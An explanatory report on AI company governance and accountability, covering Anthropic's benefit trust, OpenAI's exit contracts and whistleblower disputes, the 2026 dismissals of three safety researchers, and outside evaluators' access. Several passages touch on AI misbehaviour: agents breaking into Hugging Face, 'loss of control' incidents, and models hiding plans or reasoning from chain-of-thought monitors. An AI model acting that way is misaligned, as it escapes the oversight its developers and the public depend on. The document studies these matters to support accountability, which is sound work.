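Anthropic's published description also says that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic says it included this as a failsafe because the arrangement was an experiment. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had not published the size of that supermajority, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might overrule the trustees. His "maybe" was appropriate, because a threshold of 85 percent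 that needed the founders' votes would protect the Trust well, but a lower one that investors could reach among themselves would not.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is one of the few by which outsiders can try to judge the Trust. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approves changes after consulting the trustees. The trustees presumably heard about the plan before it took effect in February 2026, but Anthropic has not said whether they agreed with it or failed to prevent it.

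The Trust is also untested in a crisis like OpenAI's. If directors elected by the trustees dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's staff would have much the same financial reasons to follow him as OpenAI's staff had to follow Altman. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, could offer them jobs.

### What a stock-market listing changes

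In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. A listing makes some information easier to get. American rules require listed companies to file their charters and to report a chief executive's departure within four business days. Lawyers can sue over misleading statements to investors, so executives have to be more careful about what they claim about their safety work. If a pause in training is likely to affect revenue, the company may have to tell investors.

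But a listing also makes caution expensive. OpenAI was unlisted when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, so no share price fell. A listed company that did the same could lose tens of billions of dollars in market value within hours, and its employees' savings would fall too. Directors would still have the right to order the pause, but thousands of people could see how much money it had cost them.

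Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose. If the company is unlisted, the people suing must together own at least 2 percent of its shares. If it is listed, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Shareholders who meet the threshold could sue if they thought Anthropic was neglecting either its mission or its profits. People who own no shares can't sue under this rule, even if a dangerous model would harm them.

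## Exit contracts, equity and the price of speaking

Outsiders can challenge a company's safety decisions only if someone tells them what those decisions were. Current and former employees know the most about these decisions, and they often own shares in the company. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI without promising never to criticise it risked losing equity they had already earned.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

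On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Admitting that the agreement existed also breached it. According to the passage of her report that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, leavers who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

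OpenAI staff held their equity as "units" in a holding company. Under that company's documents, leavers would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days. OpenAI put a ban on criticizing the company in the same exit papers. In two cases Vox examined, the offer expired after only seven days. OpenAI refused one leaver's request for an extra week to review the papers and warned another leaver that not signing "could impact your equity".

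Most people gave in. One person hired a lawyer and held out, and OpenAI then made a different threat. Unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company arranges for staff to sell their equity to investors. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for years. With this approach, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nobody's equity away.

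People who sign away a legal right when they leave a job usually get something new in return, such as severance pay. Departing OpenAI employees instead got to keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Signers also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", according to contract language quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong forum post. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether a former employee who stayed silent or spoke politely about the company had signed or simply had no complaints. The post asked former staff to declare publicly whether they were free to speak, and collected the answers in a spreadsheet. As more people declared themselves free, those who did not answer would seem more likely to be bound, though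 some may simply have disliked being asked.

The post initially described a second clause, on "non-interference", as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only stopped departing employees from stealing the company's business relationships, and a correction to the post says he may be right. If so, the contract was somewhat narrower than its critics first thought. The ban on criticism was still as broad as Vox had reported.

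### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit contract. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. He wrote on LessWrong that it was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000.

He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI's leaders but could not publish the company's secrets. Outsiders often confuse confidentiality agreements with non-disparagement agreements. Ending non-disparagement agreements lets former staff say that they distrust a company, but they may still be unable to reveal the evidence that made them distrust it.

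News reports said that Kokotajlo gave up his equity, and he had good reason to believe he was doing so when he made the decision. But OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested equity, even for people who had refused to sign exit contracts, so he appears to have risked the money without losing it.

### What Sam Altman knew

The day after Piper's first article, Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause one of the few things that had embarrassed him as chief executive, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

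Vox then published the documents, which Gizmodo read as suggesting that Altman did know. The holding company's documents, dated April 10, 2023, gave OpenAI wide power to cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale, and Altman's was the only name on their signature page. Kwon and the head of personnel, Diane Yoon, had signed a letter telling departing employees to sign the release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

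Altman's signature proves that he approved the power to cancel equity, but not that he knew the personnel department was using it to obtain signatures. He may not even have read those passages, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare for them. Kwon's position is more awkward because the letter he signed contains the threat in one plain sentence. By his own account, his team also knew about the problem for about a month, but OpenAI announced no change until a journalist had written about it.

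Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity was also less reassuring than it sounded, because the company never has to cancel any if nearly everyone signs the exit contract. A departing employee with $2 million in equity who saw a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat would face an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking.

By May 23, OpenAI had apologised more fully. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said it was contacting former employees to release them from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. These mutual agreements are fairer than one-sided ones, but they equally prevent former employees from criticising the company in public.

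The threat about share sales remained. OpenAI first said only that it did not expect to stop former employees from selling at the same price as everyone else. In June, CNBC reported that the company had changed its rules to treat current and former staff the same way in tender offers. By then, few people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from the contract, but Piper was confident that it had done so widely.

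### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Withdrawing a contract does not settle whether it was legal in the first place. On July 1, 2024, lawyers for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint they had filed, as Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. The SEC forbids anyone to obstruct a person from telling it about a possible breach of securities law. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had done this in four ways:

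- the ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC;
- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- staff had to give up the payments that the government offers whistleblowers.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers also wanted the SEC to check whether OpenAI's corrections went far enough. Their lawyers cited the engineering company KBR, which the SEC had punished in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact affected employees. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This only partly addressed the complaint, because just one of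 the four allegations was about criticism.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had worked on whistleblower law for years, wrote to Altman on August 1 to ask for OpenAI's new contracts, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of employees who had asked the company for permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). If no employees had asked, either they had nothing to report or they were afraid to ask.

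More than two years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have examined the contracts and closed the case without saying so.

A recent case suggests that a penalty against OpenAI would have been small. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because 148 former staff had signed away their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI is alleged to have used the same kind of waiver. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) puts the fine at $1,000 per contract and calls it a significant drop from many earlier penalties. J.P. Morgan had paid $18 million over a similar restriction in January 2024. At Foot Locker's rate, 1,000 unlawful agreements would have cost OpenAI $1 million, half of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose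 by refusing to sign one.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included the terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had concluded that the practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard contracts since June 1, shortly after the OpenAI story broke. He also said it would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

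McCandlish also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, replied that his own agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden him to mention that it existed. Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's because employees who refused them when leaving lost severance pay but kept everything they had already earned. But the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way, and Anthropic publicly corrected this only after someone else raised it. In October 2024, it added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause existed.

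### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, between OpenAI's correction and Anthropic's, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments cannot, and that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

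1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no company may punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company should support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to those bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
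4. The company should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Hilton. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

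Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories could reply that they were protesting confidentiality agreements. Those agreements excuse them from publishing documents, but a reader still could not use the letter to judge whether OpenAI had been reckless. The case for the four principles doesn't depend on whether it had, because a well-run company would also benefit from hearing its employees' concerns.

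OpenAI pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder noted that the committee at the time included Altman, the chief executive. Someone with a complaint about him would have had little reason to take it to the committee rather than to a journalist.

By late 2026 the four principles had fared as follows:

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
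|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom to criticise without losing equity | Largely met since May 2024, except for mutual agreements | Largely met since mid-2024 | No comparable exit terms have come to light, and no specific promise is known | No specific promise is known |
| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an outside body | Partly met by an internal hotline | Partly met by anonymous reports of breaches of its scaling policy | Internal route only | Internal route only |
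| 3. Open criticism | Disputed since it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 | Two research leads publicly backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026 | Nanda signed the letter by name, but the company has tightened its review of papers | Devin Kim says it fired him for raising concerns |
| 4. No punishment for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No known promise | No known promise | No known promise | No known promise |

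Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, which explains some of the similarity in the second row. This still falls short of what the signatories asked for, because the company runs the channel.

The first principle has been the most successful, probably because companies lose so little by adopting it. Dropping a ban on criticism reveals none of a company's secrets, and after May 2024 keeping one would have been embarrassing. Adopting the fourth would be much riskier. Confidential information about risks can include instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, and a company can't sensibly let each of several thousand employees decide when to publish them. The signatories partly accepted this, agreeing that staff should use an internal process first once an adequate one existed, and should not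 release confidential material unnecessarily. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, and an employee about to publish will usually disagree with the employer about that.

### What silence is worth before a listing

Equity affects people's choices even when no contract forbids them to speak. Suppose that an Anthropic employee in the autumn of 2026 has options to buy 100,000 shares at $3 each, close to the average of $2.91 in the company's filing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The employee has earned 40,000 of these options and will earn the other 60,000 over the next three years. At the listing price of $83 a share, each option is worth $80 before tax, so the vested options are worth $3.2 million and the unvested ones $4.8 million.

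The table compares the employee's choices under Anthropic's current approach, the threat OpenAI used before May 2024, and a ban on taking part in company share sales.

| Choice | Vested equity is safe | Company cancels critics' vested equity | Company bars critics from share sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and keep silent | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Leave quietly | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
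| Leave and speak | $3.2 million | $0 | $3.2 million on paper, with no sale until a listing |

If vested equity is safe, an employee who leaves loses $4.8 million and loses nothing more by speaking out afterwards. The main financial reason to keep quiet is then to keep the job. Under OpenAI's old threat to cancel vested equity, speaking out would cost a further $3.2 million. The ban on selling shares matters most when the company may not go public for years, if ever.

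The employee could also stay and speak. If there were a 25 percent chance that the company would immediately dismiss them, their expected holding would be $3.2 million plus three quarters of $4.8 million, or $6.8 million, more than double what they would keep by resigning to speak. This assumes that dismissed employees keep their vested equity. OpenAI's old documents let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". If the company did so, the same 25 percent risk would lower the expected holding to $6 million.

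Other terms have more effect on when people leave than on whether they speak. Many start-ups give leavers only 90 days to use their options. This employee would need $120,000 to buy the vested shares, and might owe tax on the gain before being able to sell any. At a 40 percent tax rate and $83 a share, the tax would be $1.28 million. Someone without that much cash has to wait for a listing or a tender offer. In April 2026, selected Anthropic shareholders, including former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each in a tender offer, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

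After a company lists its shares, it gradually loses most of its power to decide which former employees can sell. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 percent after the company's annual results. The staged restrictions also cover former employees, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further sale dates well into 2027. The schedule depends on dates and financial results, so a critic can sell as soon as anyone else in the same position.

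The employee in the example would still have 90 percent of the vested holding, or $2.88 million, unsold after the first day. If public criticism then lowered the share price by 5 percent, or $4.15, the employee would lose $149,400 on the remaining 36,000 options, far less than the $3.2 million at stake under OpenAI's old terms. But other shareholders, including the employee's friends, would also lose 5 percent, and some people might find that harder to face than their own loss.

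Anthropic will also make most staff schedule later sales in advance, fixing the number of shares, the price and the date. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says many will have to wait 60 days between making such a plan and selling. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it could also protect an honest critic from being accused of selling shares just before publishing bad news.

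### Coxon's equity, and money that frees people to speak

Jacob Coxon had no vested equity to lose when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The headline describes him as giving up his equity, but he gave up equity he would have earned by staying, whereas Kokotajlo risked equity he already owned. OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait in December 2025, so under its newer terms four months of work could have left him with a small holding.

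Coxon still owns OpenAI equity from his previous job. That probably explains how he could pledge to donate equity after leaving Anthropic with none. By criticising both companies, he also risked reducing the value of that equity.

After Kokotajlo refused to sign, some LessWrong readers discussed raising money to cover part of what he expected to lose, so that others would be less afraid to refuse. Such a fund could help people who can't afford the risk. But companies could say that any critic who accepted the money had been paid to criticise them, unless the fund paid people for refusing a restrictive contract whether or not they later criticised anyone.

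Many Anthropic employees no longer need a fund. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former staff could hold at least $1 million each in vested equity at the listing. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 non-founders had at least $100 million. Reuters could not verify either estimate, and the filing doesn't show how the equity is distributed. But even if the true numbers are half as large, hundreds of people can now leave without worrying about money again.

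The early employees among them probably include many of Anthropic's most senior staff. Samuel Marks, who leads one of its research teams, has said that the most senior people at AI companies are also the most worried about the technology. If fear of losing money was keeping them quiet, more of them should speak out as they sell their shares during 2027. If few do, the more likely explanation is that they still believe Anthropic should be in the race.

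## Dismissals and the internal routes for raising concerns

An employee who wants a problem fixed, and also wants to keep the job and the unvested shares, will usually start by telling someone at work. OpenAI's rules and committees give that employee five places to go:

1. A manager can fix the problem or pass it on.
2. An internal hotline takes anonymous reports.
3. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release.
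4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release.
5. An outside assessor such as METR can investigate and publish its findings, within limits it has agreed with OpenAI.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold the most sensitive details. Without this right, people outside the testing teams might never learn of a problem to report.

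Anthropic's published route is narrower. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer can go to the board. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An employee who thought this was dangerous would have had no breach to report, because Anthropic had changed the rule openly.

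In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, so outsiders could not compare their rules on who reads a report or what happens to it. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators had asked whether OpenAI itself forbade retaliation and provided whistleblower channels, as it required its suppliers to do.

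### The warnings before Hugging Face

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report of September 29, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face months later.

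The Times saw the messages, so this is better evidence than a former employee's memory of a conversation. The executives read the warning and chose the release date, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. What they did is more damaging, because they can't say that nobody told them. OpenAI has since acknowledged that before the attack it monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which fits the employees' complaint. The report does not show whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught the agents, or whether the employees went to the hotline or the board after the executives turned them down.

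Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster". The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Outside security researchers told the Times similar stories. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, first called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and OpenAI paid the company $6,500. Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, said that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT sat in the official reporting programme until he directly contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded quickly.

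*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management and predicted that the Times report would feature in lawsuits. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as describing 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

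### Gebru, Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

In November 2020, Timnit Gebru's managers at Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's efforts on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

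Gebru says she did not resign. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper overlooked relevant research and that her team had submitted it for review only a day before its deadline. The paper was published in March 2021, so anyone can judge his criticism of its contents, but its quality doesn't determine whether an offer to leave under certain conditions counts as a resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

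In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the company's board. By his account, covered in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR then gave him a warning, and people at the company later questioned him about his loyalty.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired over alleged leaks, but it was not clear what they had supposedly leaked. That June, Aschenbrenner said his alleged leak was a planning document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than given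 another warning.

OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. He accepts that he shared the document, so the question is whether OpenAI would also have dismissed someone who had shared it but never annoyed the company's leaders.

Outsiders have even less to examine in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy. She had told colleagues that she opposed the plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her dismissal was connected to the issues she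 had raised. Nobody has published the evidence for the discrimination claim. OpenAI later shelved the erotica plan, which suggests that her advice was reasonable but doesn't show why she lost her job.

### Monitorability and the METR inquiry

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wanted people to remain able to read what AI systems are thinking. Reasoning models such as o3 write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent that is planning to cheat on a test may write the plan down, and a person or another AI system can catch it.

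Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The ability could easily be lost because words are a slow way for a neural network to reason. Each step inside the network produces long lists of numbers that hold far more information than a word does. A model that passed those numbers directly from one step to the next, which researchers call "neuralese", might reason better and leave nothing for people to read. No developer wants to give up that advantage unless its competitors do too.

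The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of what followed, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

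Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers were reading the agents' chains of thought to work out how the Hugging Face attack happened. The company also agreed to let METR investigate, but staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

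### The leak investigation

On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. On October 1 the company confirmed that it had parted with three people but did not name them.

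| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details in writing | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property | The same |
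| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive | The access itself was not the problem |

Wang's case is the most puzzling. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reports that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she had finished, nearly a year before her dismissal. If so, OpenAI left her access in place for months after she asked to have it removed. But if the access itself was not the problem, OpenAI must object to something she did with it or to something else, and it has not said what.

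Korbak's descriptions don't match perfectly either. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR. He and Balesni later told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had also cited the disappearing messages. This may be the same complaint in more detail, since the messages were part of how he communicated.

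Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving The Information anything confidential. All three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside.

### The letter of October 8

The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on October 8. In the three requests that thezvi prints, they asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as a pretext for retreating from it, to keep frontier models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and people elsewhere. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

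They also defended their conduct in the letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and discussed their outside contacts with directors and top executives. None of those directors or executives appears to have publicly confirmed or denied this. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the letter also states that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the employee accepts that he shared something but insists that it contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI could prevent such disputes by having someone check documents before employees share them externally.

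In a note reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said they had championed the three researchers' voices and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. This implies that OpenAI doesn't fully accept Wang's description of an innocent mistake. A spokesperson had also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to Cadena 3's *Investigadores de OpenAI despedidos rechazan acusaciones y advierten sobre un efecto paralizante*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

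### What each side has shown

OpenAI and the three researchers agree on more than the headlines suggest:

- OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation.
- Korbak worked with METR on OpenAI's behalf.
- Wang had access to an executive's email.
- OpenAI should do what the letter's three requests recommend.

They disagree about whether any of the three mishandled confidential information, whether their outside contacts went beyond what OpenAI allowed, and whether their warnings contributed to the dismissals.

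OpenAI has not publicly identified what information the researchers allegedly leaked, who received it, when, or which policy it says they broke. The researchers have not published the authorisation Balesni says he had, or any message that ties the dismissals to their warnings. Nobody has shown who spoke to The Information. The disappearing messages, once deleted, cannot be used to prove a leak or to clear the people suspected of one.

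Both accounts could be partly true. Staff may have used Signal with outsiders for months while managers ignored it. The three would then have followed the norms but broken a written rule. OpenAI would have had grounds to dismiss them, but also a choice about when to start enforcing the rule and against whom.

The timing alone proves little. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the three say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slower pace. If OpenAI dismissed 2 percent of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, about two of those 400 would lose their jobs in any three months regardless of the petition. Many signatories also appear to have kept their jobs, which counts against the idea that OpenAI punishes everyone who speaks up. But the three researchers were not a random sample, because they had been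 central to the METR inquiry and the campaign for monitorability, both of which could hurt OpenAI.

It would have been "deeply stupid", as thezvi put it, for OpenAI to dismiss three well-known safety researchers for their opinions a few weeks after the biggest safety scandal in its history, which is a reason to doubt that it did. But companies sometimes do stupid things, and he notes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. Girish Sastry, a former employee, complained that the company habitually gives vague explanations and expects people to forget.

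OpenAI's silence weakens its own case more than the researchers' because OpenAI holds the investigation's records. KJZZ reports that Balesni has invited the company to put any specific concerns to the three researchers in writing. Employers have good legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former staff in public, but those reasons don't prevent OpenAI from accepting that invitation.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed. By early December no court or outside investigator appeared to have ruled on the dismissals.

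### Why outside reviewers need what companies hide

An assessor needs to know how a model reasons to judge whether people can monitor it. If some of the reasoning happens in numbers instead of words, the written part may look harmless while the important steps are invisible. But the design behind this is also what a competitor would most like to copy. The leak OpenAI was investigating was about such a design.

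The companies also worry that an assessor who learns one developer's secrets may later work for another. Some information loses its commercial value when an assessor summarises it. For example, a competitor learns little about how to build a model from the sentence "The model hid its plan in 3 percent of tests." The competitor may learn a lot from an explanation of why the model hid its plan, but another safety researcher would need that explanation to check the finding.

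Anthropic lets METR see nearly everything except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Because METR can't inspect the architecture directly, it is harder for it to judge whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. It can still give the model problems that take many steps to solve, then check whether the written reasoning contains those steps. If the model gets the answers right while writing very little, it is doing some of the reasoning without writing it down. This kind of test can reveal a problem, but it gives less assurance than knowing how the model works.

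### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and announced its agreement with METR on October 15. A week later, METR and Redwood described a pilot they had run at OpenAI that summer, separate from the Hugging Face inquiry. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the pilot's terms. On November 16, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detail about its conditions, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces.

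| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six | Two, for three weeks | Six, for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use | Internal code and documents, with an escort and devices that stayed on site | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved |
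| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | A broad summary, while OpenAI received all 61 pages | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | The assessors could not independently disclose them | For confidentiality only, and Apollo can explain their effect |

Anthropic's terms with METR on conversations and publication are clearly better. But METR is the only organisation with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs permission to publish.

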